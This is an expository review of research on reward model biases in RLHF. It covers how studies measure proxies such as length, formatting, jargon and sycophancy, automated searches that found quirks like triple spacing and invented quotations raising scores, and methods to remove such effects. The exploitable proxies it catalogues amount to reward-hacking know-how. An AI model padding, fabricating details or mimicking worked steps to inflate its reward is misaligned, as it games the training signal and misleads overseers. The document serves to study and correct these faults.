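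The same problem affects the correlations, because a reward model always makes the same choice between the same two responses and people don't. Bharadwaj and colleagues read the model's higher correlation as a sign that reward models amplify small patterns in the data, but some of the difference would appear without any amplification. A better test would convert the difference in the model's scores into a predicted share of votes and compare that with the actual share.

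This objection doesn't explain the results for length and jargon. On most of those pairs, people chose the version with less of the attribute, so a reward model that had learned their preferences would have a skew well below the human skew. The reward models' skews were instead more than 26 points above the human skew.

### Which people set the standard

All four reward models were trained on the same public collection of preference pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of those pairs for imbalances. When only one response in a pair was structured as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. A reward model could have learned to reward both attributes from these labels.

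For jargon, however, the human choices in the training labels show a slight preference for it, while the people in the experiment rejected it in about four pairs out of five. Judged by the training labels, the reward models' skew of 47.5% isn't too high.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that an attribute is more noticeable when a rewrite isolates it than when it occurs in natural text alongside other differences. One of their rewrites changes "healthy blood pressure" to "hemodynamic homeostasis", which most readers would notice and find useless. In ordinary data, technical terms often appear in answers that show more expertise. Confounding may therefore make the estimate from natural text too high, while exaggerated wording may make the estimate from rewrites too low.

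People also disagree with one another. The published agreement rate counts a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as two thirds, so we can calculate how many pairs were unanimous if we leave out ties and three-way splits.

| Attribute | Agreement rate | Unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 85.7% | 56 of 98 |
| Structure | 80.7% | 40 of 95 |
| Jargon | 77.3% | 29 of 91 |
| Sycophancy | 74.1% | 19 of 85 |
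| Length | 71.9% | 14 of 89 |

If all three voters chose at random, a quarter of the pairs would be unanimous and the agreement rate would be 75%. The agreement rates for length and sycophancy are no higher than that. The votes on length can still show a general preference for shorter answers, but the majority vote on any single pair is weak evidence about which version is better. Even an excellent reward model's scores would often conflict with it, so high miscalibration on these two attributes is partly due to using the majority vote as the standard.

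Agreement was highest for vagueness, but the three voters on that attribute were the researchers themselves, because the questions required expertise. They had already called a preference for vague answers to such questions a clear flaw, so their votes are probably right but aren't an independent check.

Length influences experts too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practicing lawyers judge legal work that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The lawyers chose the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. Because better versions tended to be longer, the researchers regenerated the weaker version in 300 comparisons to make it the longer one. Returning lawyers then judged the new pairs.

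If being longer helps the better version as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' preference for quality was associated with length. A share above half implies that lawyers chose the weaker version more often than the better one when the weaker version was longer. Yang and colleagues don't call this a bias, because good legal work may need more words to cover exceptions and competing arguments. But a reward model that matched these lawyers perfectly would pass the human standard and could still fail the correctness standard.

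### Retraining toward the human standard

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given attribute, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and left the preference unchanged. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per attribute. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

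| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. The improvement in miscalibration is clear only for vagueness and jargon, since the intervals for the other three attributes include zero.

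For structure, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%. Both increases could be due to chance, but a plausible cause is that the reward models already preferred lists about as often as people did, and sycophancy less often, so reducing these preferences moved the models away from the human standard. In every new training pair, the response with the attribute is the rejected one. Training on such pairs can therefore keep lowering a reward model's preference for an attribute even after it matches the human preference.

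By the zero-effect standard, the same retraining reduced the bias for structure but increased it for jargon. The skew for structure fell from 89.5% to about 80%, which is closer to an even split. The skew for jargon started near an even split, at 47.5%, and fell to about 22%, which is a strong bias against jargon. By the human standard, however, jargon was one of the two clear successes.

### Benchmarks that set style against substance

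The correctness standard requires only pairs in which one answer is known to be better, not human votes on style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides such a test, built from 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings, lists and other formatting.

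Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. In the three normal ones, both responses have the same style. In the three easy ones, the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the three hard ones, the incorrect response does. If $c$ is the correct response's lead when the styles match and $s$ is the bonus for the more elaborate style, the lead is

$$\text{easy: } c+s,\qquad \text{normal: } c,\qquad \text{hard: } c-s$$

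The reward model with the best average in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. Style could therefore often outweigh correctness, but these percentages don't give the size of $s$ in points, because doubling every score would double both $c$ and $s$ and leave the accuracies unchanged.

The accuracies can indicate how large $s$ is relative to the variation in $c$. If $c$ follows a normal distribution and $s$ is the same for every pair, the style bonus was about 0.66 standard deviations of $c$ for Skywork and about 0.36 for Nemotron-340B-Reward, which scored 81.0% on easy comparisons and 56.1% on hard ones.

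One published example shows why the distinction matters. A correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. That 0.19-point effect is small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it would give the longer wrong sentence only a 55% chance of beating the shorter one. But it was enough to put the longer wrong sentence above the correct one, because the error had lowered the score by only 0.01.

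High accuracy on hard comparisons can also come from a bias in the other direction. Among the 20 models with the best averages, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on hard comparisons, at 69.4%, but only 57.5% on easy ones. It apparently scored plainer answers higher, which helps when the wrong answer is the elaborate one.

The styles differ in content too. In the general-knowledge part, concise correct answers averaged 40 tokens and detailed ones 351, so the detailed answers must contain information that the concise ones lack. A user might reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one minor error to a single correct sentence, but the benchmark counts that choice as wrong.

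Newer reward models still often get these comparisons wrong. In *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), five reward models were right on 44.6% to 60.0% of hard comparisons before any correction, averaging 52.5%. On arena votes in which people had chosen against the favored style, their accuracy ranged from 20.3% to 50.7%. This second test is severe because it contains only exceptions to people's average taste in style, so even a reward model that had learned that taste perfectly would do badly on it.

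### Counting the verdicts that an attribute reverses

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases, including biases toward length, attractive formatting, citations, confident tone and sycophancy. To test most of the attributes found in the response text itself, they used a language model to remove the attribute from the better response in a human-labeled pair and add it to the worse one. A stronger model then discarded pairs in which the better response no longer seemed better. The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after these changes.

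Counting only originally correct verdicts is meant to separate bias from error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error, but not because of an irrelevant attribute. The paper's own definition of bias includes any systematic effect, but the sensitivity rate, like the correctness standard, registers only effects large enough to reverse a verdict.

Across 18 judges, the sensitivity rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a small model fine-tuned for judging. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs was a poor predictor of this rate. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B were both right on about 83% of those pairs, but their sensitivity rates were 11.4% and 23.3%.

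Some reversals have little to do with the attribute. For the more robust of those two reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2, 288 correct verdicts became wrong and 243 wrong ones became correct. If the attributes consistently raised the model's scores, far fewer verdicts should have become correct. The near balance suggests that many of the reversals came from general sensitivity to rewording, which *Compared to What?* found with harmless paraphrases. The filtering could also have produced some of the new correct verdicts, because it kept pairs in which the better response was still recognizably better.

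Zhou and colleagues also report average score margins, which are closer to an effect size. Skywork-Reward-V2's average margin between the better and worse response fell by 0.61 points, from 9.15 to 8.54. In most of the tests both responses changed, so the loss combines the effect of removing an attribute from one with the effect of adding it to the other. A loss of that size would not change which response scores higher in a typical pair, but it would if the two scores were already close.

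### Social bias and benchmark scores

For gender and race, matching human judges would be a poor goal, because people can be prejudiced. If two answers differ only in whether a technician is "he" or "she", the natural standard is zero effect. JudgeBiasBench tests this by putting a sentence such as "I am a woman" before the better answer. A lower score for that answer is weak evidence of prejudice, since a reward model might penalize any irrelevant opening.

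Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, used cleaner comparisons. One dataset, WinoGender, changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's occupation. Another, StereoSet, gives a short context and three possible next sentences: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is irrelevant. They report the log odds that a model prefers one option, so zero means an even split.

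Among 24 models, including some policies whose own probabilities served as rewards, those with higher RewardBench scores were better at recognizing safe and ethical answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80. They also avoided stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52) more often. But the benchmark score had no clear relationship with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37, p = 0.07) or with the size of a model's preference between male and female pronouns (−0.09). The correlations for race and religion mostly reflect differences between families of base models and disappear within families.

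An overall average can hide these differences. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 preferred the stereotype in about 64% of StereoSet's gender pairs and the sentence that contradicted it in about 57% of the race pairs. The two tendencies nearly canceled, so the model's log odds across all of StereoSet were −0.04, which looks neutral.

Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a reward model to prefer irrelevant sentences. Of the five reward models that the researchers studied most closely, four preferred a stereotypical sentence that fit the context to an irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of pairs. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, avoided stereotypes most strongly and chose the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs.

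Length could have explained the models' preferences, because the irrelevant sentences averaged 6.6 words and the stereotypical ones 8.4. Ghazaryan and Dönmez first used a regression to estimate each model's preference between sentences of equal length. This adjustment changed the log odds by at most 0.11. They then replaced each irrelevant sentence with one of matching length from elsewhere in the dataset, and every model's preference kept its direction and became slightly stronger. The pronoun comparisons didn't need a length control because the versions had identical token counts.

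The wording of the prompt mattered more. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text moved InternLM2-7B's log odds of choosing the irrelevant sentence from +0.23 to −1.93, in line with the other four models. On the pronoun test, a similar instruction cut Skywork's preference for male pronouns from 1.01 to 0.44. Processing the same texts in batches of a different size changed 2% to 20% of the pronoun decisions, depending on the model, so small differences on that test may be numerical noise.

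## Finding attributes nobody thought to test

An auditor has to name an attribute before measuring its effect, so a proxy that nobody names goes unmeasured. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that on some topics a leading reward model gives higher scores to text with three spaces between the words. An audit of length, lists and flattery would have missed this. When Fein and colleagues checked five strong reward models for familiar faults, they also found new ones, related to the styles of particular language models and to the order of answers.

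Researchers first use data to propose candidate attributes, then test each one by editing responses and rescoring them. The proposals can include many bad guesses, as long as the test reliably rejects them.

### Edits along a preset list

The contrastive explanations of Jiang and colleagues provide the testing stage. For each of their 15 preset attributes, GPT-4o edits a response, mainly around the words that bear on that attribute. In 69% of HH-RLHF comparisons about harmlessness and 80% of those about helpfulness, each of the two responses had at least one edit that reversed the ranking. This happened in 33% of comparisons in HelpSteer2, where responses are much longer. When GPT-4o made random edits with no attribute to guide it, the figures were 22%, 21% and 4%, respectively.

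These edits can reveal unexpected effects. In one comparison, a user asks about betting on dog fights, and the reward model correctly prefers the reply that avoids the question. But making that reply disrespectful raised its score, and so did adding incorrect information. The edits revealed the effect of disrespect only because the preset list of attributes included appropriateness and neutrality. They would not have tested an attribute unrelated to those on the list.

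### An explainer that learns from the reward model

RewardExplainer, the method of He and colleagues, has no preset list. A small language model, the explainer, reads a pair of responses that a reward model has ranked. It then names specific behaviors that the higher-scoring response shows more clearly, such as restating an equation before solving it. Training has five steps:

1. GPT-4o writes candidate behaviors for 4,825 pairs, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
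2. The explainer proposes behaviors for 4,000 pairs, with four attempts at each pair.
3. GPT-5.4-mini adds each behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one.
4. The reward model scores both rewrites. A behavior passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
5. The explainer trains on the results, with the behaviors that passed as preferred outputs and an equal number of failures as rejected ones. This step uses direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

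He and colleagues then tested three behaviors for each of 300 new pairs. The table gives the share that passed in both directions, for an explainer built on the language model Qwen3-4B.

| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | Explainer after step 1 | Explainer after step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
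| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

After step 1, the explainer does no better than GPT-4o, the model it imitates. The improvement over GPT-4o comes from the reward model's feedback.

The contrastive explanations seem to do badly mostly because they name irrelevant attributes. A preset attribute can't explain the ranking if it hardly differs between the two responses. For FsfairX, 65% of the contrastive explanations failed both the removal and addition tests, against 25% of the trained explainer's behaviors. The gap was much smaller among those that passed the removal test, where 74% of the contrastive explanations and 83% of the explainer's behaviors also passed the addition test.

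In one example of what the method can find, two responses to a prompt used to test RM-Mistral-7B try to solve the equation $2v-24+26=0$, and both get it wrong (the answer is −1). The model gave 4.8 to the response with worked steps and 2.4 to the bare answer. Adding steps to the bare answer raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing them from the other response lowered its score by 3.6. The reward model seems to reward the appearance of a worked solution.

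### What a two-way pass leaves open

Any change in the expected direction counts as a pass, so a behavior worth 0.01 points passes as easily as one worth 3. Each test also compares an original response with a single rewrite, without the double-rewrite correction. Suppose the behavior is worth $\tau$ points in both responses, and rewriting adds $c$ points for other reasons, such as better grammar. The changes in score are then

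$$\text{adding: }\ \tau+c,\qquad\qquad \text{removing: }\ -\tau+c$$

The first is positive and the second negative only if $\tau>|c|$. A rewriter that improves everything by the same amount therefore can't make an irrelevant behavior pass, but it can make a rewarded behavior fail. With $\tau=0.3$ and $c=0.5$, the changes are +0.8 and +0.2, and the behavior fails because removing it didn't lower the score. Half the difference between the two changes is still 0.3, the correct effect, but this information is lost if only pass or fail is recorded.

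The test doesn't protect against side effects that differ between the two directions. If adding a behavior also adds useful content, and removing it also removes useful content, an irrelevant behavior can pass the test in both directions.

A published example shows how large a rewrite's side effect might be. The behavior being tested was inviting the user to say which type of wave they meant. The lower-scoring response ended by asking whether there are water waves on the moon. The rewriter replaced that question with the invitation, and the score rose by 2.5 points. Removing a similar invitation from the higher-scoring response lowered its score by only 0.3 points, so much of the gain may have come from deleting the question about the moon.

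Such errors can also affect training, because the explainer learns to propose behaviors that pass, whether the reward model rewards the behavior itself or something the rewriter tends to add with it. The final evaluation used a different rewriter, GPT-5-mini, but it comes from the same company as the first and may make similar additions.

### Six suspect behaviors

He and colleagues used the explainer on 50 pairs to look for faults in RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a behavior only if it passed both ways and came from a pair where the reward model disagreed with the human preference. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the results into six behaviors, which He and colleagues illustrate with rewrites of one answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

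| Behavior | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the same estimate in a second sentence |
| Polished prestige style | Uses "may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately" |
| Contextual mirroring | Begins by restating the earlier accuracy given in the question |
| Scope broadening | Brings up precision and recall, which the user didn't ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
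| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence of 80–90%, which the question doesn't support |

These descriptions are more useful to an auditor than broad labels such as "length" or "confidence", because each suggests a specific edit. But 50 pairs is a small sample, especially since only the disagreements counted, so the six behaviors are best treated as hypotheses to test on new pairs.

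### Passing by luck

When an auditor tests many attributes, some with no effect are likely to pass by chance. Suppose an auditor tests 320 attributes, of which 20 really raise the score. The test detects a real effect 80% of the time and wrongly passes an attribute with no effect 5% of the time. On average, 16 attributes with real effects pass, along with $0.05\times300=15$ with no effect, so nearly half of the findings are false.

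If the auditor retests these 31 attributes on new prompts, about 13 real effects and fewer than one false one should pass again. Retesting on the original prompts wouldn't help, because the chance patterns that let false effects pass would still be there.

Selecting the best candidates also makes their effects look larger than they are. If none of the 320 attributes had any effect and each estimate had a standard error of 0.3 points, the highest estimate would be about 0.9 points on average. A new estimate for the same attribute, made on a new sample, would be around zero.

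RewardExplainer's two-way test on a single pair is far more lenient than a 5% test. If rewording moves each score up or down at random, a behavior with no effect has a one-in-four chance of passing. These chance passes should mostly average out over thousands of training examples, but they matter a lot when an auditor draws conclusions from a few dozen pairs.

### Proposing, mutating and retesting

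Wang and colleagues built retesting into their search. They count an attribute as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but a language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the response with the attribute less than half the time. This resembles the human standard from the previous section, with the judge replacing people.

The search covers one topic at a time, such as Python debugging or medical advice. Six language models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring answers. Its instructions don't mention reward model biases, because mentioning them might lead it to repeat well-known ones. A rewriter adds each feature to sample answers to find the most promising features, and in each new round a language model proposes variations on those. Each search tests 320 features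 in total.

Wang and colleagues test the finalists on a second set of prompts, using three rewriters from different companies. At this stage they apply a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested, and remove duplicates and attributes that people wouldn't consider undesirable. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time, 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics remained. A stricter test on a third set of prompts required a significant effect with at least two of the three rewriters. Of the 17 candidates, 10 passed it for both the reward model and the judge.

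The triple-spacing bias was among the ten. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the proposer suggested spelling errors, which lowered the score. The next variation, repeated words, lowered it further. The one after that, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91 points. In the final test, on questions about the assistant's political opinions, triple spaces added 1.0 to 1.3 points depending on the rewriter, but the judge chose the triple-spaced version about 2% of the time.

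The effect varied widely across topics. Triple spaces added 2.4 points when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory, but subtracted 3.7 when they wanted a workplace email. The published figures for all 20 topics average +0.07 points, so an auditor who pooled the topics could easily have concluded that spacing doesn't matter.

For questions about made-up events, the search found that the reward model favors responses with an invented quotation from an official. Wang and colleagues suspected a more general fault, so they tested specific false details of any kind. These details raised the reward model's score by 2.5 points, but the judge chose the responses containing them only 16% of the time. An attribute found by search may be a special case of a broader bias.

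Some effects are real but don't count as biases under this definition. Ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!" added about 0.9 points with every rewriter, but the judge showed no preference either way. This would still be a fault under a standard that requires zero effect.

### New prompts, same rewriter

Testing on new prompts guards against lucky samples, but not against a rewriter that makes the same unwanted change every time. One candidate attribute, using long bullet points when suggesting ideas for TikTok videos, added 6.4 points when GPT-5-mini did the rewriting but only 0.3 and 1.0 with the other two rewriters, and it failed the final test.

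GPT-5-mini was the only rewriter in the early rounds, and it gave the largest of the three estimates for 12 of the 17 finalists, compared with about six expected by chance. The search may have favored attributes for which the side effects of GPT-5-mini's rewrites happened to raise the score, or GPT-5-mini may make bolder edits.

Wang and colleagues also compared original answers with single rewrites, because the originals rarely had the attribute already. Using single rewrites hardly matters for a mechanical change such as triple spacing, but it matters more when the original is a one-line refusal such as "I can't help with that." In replies to users who believed in conspiracy theories, adding advice to see a mental health professional if the topic was distressing raised the score by 2.5 to 3.2 points, but the reward model might have rewarded any sensible second sentence. An auditor could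 test this by adding other sentences of the same length.

### What a search can miss

A proposer that studies sampled answers can suggest only what appears in them, at least in the first round. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding artificial bonuses for section headers, lists and openings such as "Sure". The proposer was most likely to notice a feature with a bonus when a moderate share of the answers had it, though each success rate came from only ten trials. Mutation can find rarer attributes, as it did with spacing. With the same number of candidates, five rounds of mutation found more than a single large batch, but the researchers ran each version only once.

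Another approach looks for candidate attributes inside the reward model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) doubted that their implementation could find unwanted features across a large dataset without guidance. Wang and colleagues had little success with this approach in early experiments.

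### Patterns in preference labels

Candidate attributes can also come from the preference labels, before anyone trains a reward model on them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) summarizes a preference dataset as a set of readable principles, which AI annotators then evaluate. A developer can inspect the principles for biases.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) expresses each candidate attribute as a short computer program that returns true or false, such as one that checks whether a text exceeds a certain length. A language model writes these programs after reading examples without their labels. Each program then runs on every example, so no judge has to decide whether the attribute is present. *UNMASK* keeps a program if its result is associated with a label in one part of the data, after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries, and again in a held-out part.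 However, attributes such as topic or writing style are hard to express as exact rules.

On RewardBench 2, this method found patterns in five of the six subsets. In the subset that tests whether responses stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned properties such as length and formatting rather than particular words. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, meaning the odds of the associated label were 161 times higher when the pattern was present. In the subset on following precise instructions, the method kept none of the 95 candidate patterns.

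Ravuru and Srivastava describe these results as recovering known reward-model biases, but they didn't test a reward model on this benchmark, so the results only describe patterns in the benchmark's labels. Some of these patterns may be legitimate, since a refusal is often the right response to a harmful request. But a reward model could use such patterns to score well on the benchmark without judging the content well.

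Their experiments with text classifiers show why the second stage is necessary. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second had an odds ratio of 10 for contradiction. But when a language model removed the combination while preserving the relationship between the sentences, neither BERT nor RoBERTa, both trained on these data, showed the expected drop in predictions of contradiction. Of the ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava found in the labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six.

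## Removing an unwanted effect from a reward model

Developers who want a reward model to stop rewarding an attribute can change its training data, its structure, or, after training, its internal activations. To check whether the change worked, they can edit the attribute in some responses, score both versions with the old and the new reward model, and see whether the gap between the two versions' scores has shrunk. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this when they rescored double rewrites after retraining. Most other work reports benchmark accuracy or the correlation between the attribute and the score, and both can improve even if the attribute's effect on the score stays the same.

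### Training on better and worse versions

The search methods in the previous section found proxies that nobody would have listed in advance, such as triple spacing. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose CROME, a training method that doesn't need a list of proxies. It needs only the attributes that ought to matter, such as factuality and relevance, which are generated by a language model.

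The language model then rewrites answers from an ordinary preference dataset, improving a weak answer on one of these attributes or making a strong answer worse on it. Each rewrite is paired with its original, and the better version is labeled as preferred. These pairs should make the reward model respond to each wanted attribute. But clearer answers are often longer, so the pairs could also train it to reward length.

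To prevent this, CROME attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Suppose two answers explain how to boil an egg, and one is clearer and longer. If the question is how to change a bicycle tire, both are useless, and neither clarity nor length should earn anything. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

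It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when either answer leads by two points.

The tie pairs have a gap, because they contain only off-topic answers. Consider a reward model with the form

$$r=\text{relevance}\times(\text{quality}+b\cdot\text{length})$$

If relevance is zero for every off-topic answer, this model satisfies all the ties for any value of $b$. It could still give on-topic answers a large bonus for length.

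Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealized setting, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of unwanted attributes. The proof assumes that every attribute is either present or absent, that the true reward depends only on wanted attributes, and that each rewrite changes exactly one of them. It also assumes that wanted attributes never influence unwanted ones. This excludes cases where making an answer clearer also makes it longer, which the tie pairs are partly meant to handle.

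The experiments used UltraFeedback as the original data and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT. RRM is an earlier method that also adds synthetic comparisons.

| | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that compares two answers | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Model that scores one answer | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

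CROME's lead over RRM was largest on safety, at 11 to 12 points. On the difficult chat questions, the CROME model that scores one answer at a time was 3.3 points less accurate than RRM.

A second benchmark, reWordBench, alters texts in ways that should preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant comments. The CROME model that compares two answers did better than RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration. Its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a 21.5% drop for RRM, so it already had much of this advantage on unaltered texts.

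This is better evidence than a correlation, because someone changed the texts without changing their meaning. But the benchmark only counts correct rankings, so it doesn't measure how large any attribute's effect was before or after training.

### Same content at a different length, and the reverse

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, target length alone. They sampled 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variant for the responses, roughly nine of each kind per pair:

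- Some variants keep the content and change the length. The rewriter adds or deletes filler, repeats or prunes sentences, paraphrases, or changes the format until the response is about as long as its rival.
- Others keep the length and change the content. The rewriter removes details, substitutes different facts, elaborates, or turns figurative language into literal statements.

A classifier then discarded variants that had changed the wrong thing.

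Suppose the reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. If it prefers B to a variant of A that has the same content but is cut to B's length, length may have decided the original ranking. Kim and colleagues call a pair length-biased if more than half of such comparisons reverse the ranking. With a reference reward model based on OpenLLaMA-3B, 47.4% of 49,861 pairs were length-biased.

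That figure comes from changing the texts, so it is closer to a causal effect than a correlation is. However, there was no second rewrite to cancel side effects, so GPT-4o-mini's style could also have reversed some rankings.

For each length-biased pair, the new training data include the reversed comparison, with B labeled better than the shortened A. They also include pairs in which an original response is labeled better than its variant with altered content. Together these make about 412,000 training pairs.

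Both kinds of label can be wrong. The label that B beats the shortened A comes from the reference reward model, so training can't correct that model's mistakes about responses of equal length. The labeling rule also treats an original response as better than a variant with altered content, but the variant isn't always worse. In one example, the original says that a singer had major success with two albums and the elaborated variant names a hit single from each, yet the rule labels the original as better.

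Kim and colleagues tested the results on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a much shorter response. Their "length-controlled accuracy" is the share of these pairs that a reward model ranks correctly.

| Reward model | Length-controlled accuracy | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 48.6% |
| Original, all weights retrained | 49.3% | 50.6% |
| Original, small set of added weights trained | 24.8% | 49.7% |
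| Trained from the base language model | 50.8% | 48.6% |

Retraining all the weights clearly removed a preference for longer responses on these pairs. But the retrained model's 50% accuracy is no better than chance, as would be expected if it stopped favoring length and had no other way to tell which response was better. The RewardBench results are consistent with this, since they are all close to 50%. On RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%, the category scores average 29% for the original model and 28% for the retrained one.

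The improvement from 24.9% to about 50% is therefore a change in the association between scores and length among existing responses. Kim and colleagues also had a more direct measure, the share of rankings reversed by a change in length, but they report it only for the model before retraining.

Policies trained on the new reward models did better. Against Llama-2-7B-chat, their length-controlled win rate was 36% to 37%, compared with 19% for a policy trained on the original reward model, and their answers were about half as long. Raw win rates rose less, from 28% to 31–33%.

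### A separate output for length

An older approach changes the reward model's structure rather than the data. ODIN, a method from 2024, replaces the single output with two, one for length and one for quality. Developers then train the policy on the quality output alone.

Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on OpenLLaMA-3B for comparison. The rebuilt model's length-controlled accuracy was 46.3%, so it had also lost most of the preference for long responses. Its RewardBench accuracy was 49.6%. The policy trained on it won 12% of length-controlled comparisons, down from 17% before reinforcement learning. These results are weak evidence about the original ODIN, which used a larger language model.

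Making the quality output uncorrelated with length has the same problem as subtracting a length trend from the scores. If complete answers are usually long, they lose credit for being complete.

### Latent variables with a guarantee

More recent methods use latent variables, hidden quantities that a network infers from the text, to try to separate wanted from unwanted information inside the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, discussed earlier for its result about differences between labelers, also covers the simpler case in which the developer can name and measure the unwanted attribute. All its experiments on text concern this case.

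The method, called CARD, divides the latent variables into a part that depends on the unwanted attribute $S$ and a part $Z_C$ that is statistically independent of it. The reward model receives only $Z_C$. The theorem states that the data determine $Z_C$, up to a reversible relabeling of its values, under these conditions:

- The latent variables generate the text through a reversible function, so that the text fixes their values.
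- Changing $S$ shifts the probability of every kind of event that involves the unwanted variables.
- The fitted model matches the true distribution of texts and attributes.

These conditions are hard to check for real text, but the definition of $Z_C$ matters more here. It counts information as free of bias only if that information is independent of $S$ in the data. In the earlier example, the more complete answer was also the longer one in 90 of the 100 pairs, so completeness would not be independent of length. CARD would have to discard completeness, or at least the part that goes with length, even though the labelers cared only about completeness. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the unwanted attribute is unrelated to quality in the data.

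CARD uses a small network built on the language models BERT and GPT-2, with a penalty on any remaining dependence between $Z_C$ and $S$. In one experiment, the researchers planted a false clue in the training data by putting "Yes, you are right." before preferred answers in 80% of the prompts where the user had suggested the correct answer, and before rejected answers in 20% of the prompts where the user's suggestion was wrong. When they varied these shares at test time, CARD's accuracy never fell below 63%, while an ordinary reward model's fell to 47%.

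In another experiment, on classifying shoe reviews, the positive training examples were all about color and the negative ones were all about size. As the link between topic and label varied, CARD's lowest accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model. But a reward model given all of CARD's latent variables, including the unwanted ones, reached 55%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from something other than discarding the unwanted variables, perhaps from the way the network compresses the text. Discarding them did reduce a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

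### Latent variables without a named attribute

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model that doesn't require the unwanted attribute to be named. It also splits its internal representation into two parts, and computes the reward from the part the paper calls causal. An extra network is trained to predict the preference labels from the other part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. Another network is trained to reconstruct the full representation from both parts, which discourages the model from discarding information.

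This procedure does not distinguish causes of the preference from correlates. If longer answers usually win, length helps predict the labels. The training objective then pushes length out of the "non-causal" part, which must not predict preferences, and the reconstruction requirement leaves the "causal" part to hold it. Penalizing the amount of information in the causal part may remove some weak or redundant clues, but it would be just as likely to remove a weak clue to real quality.

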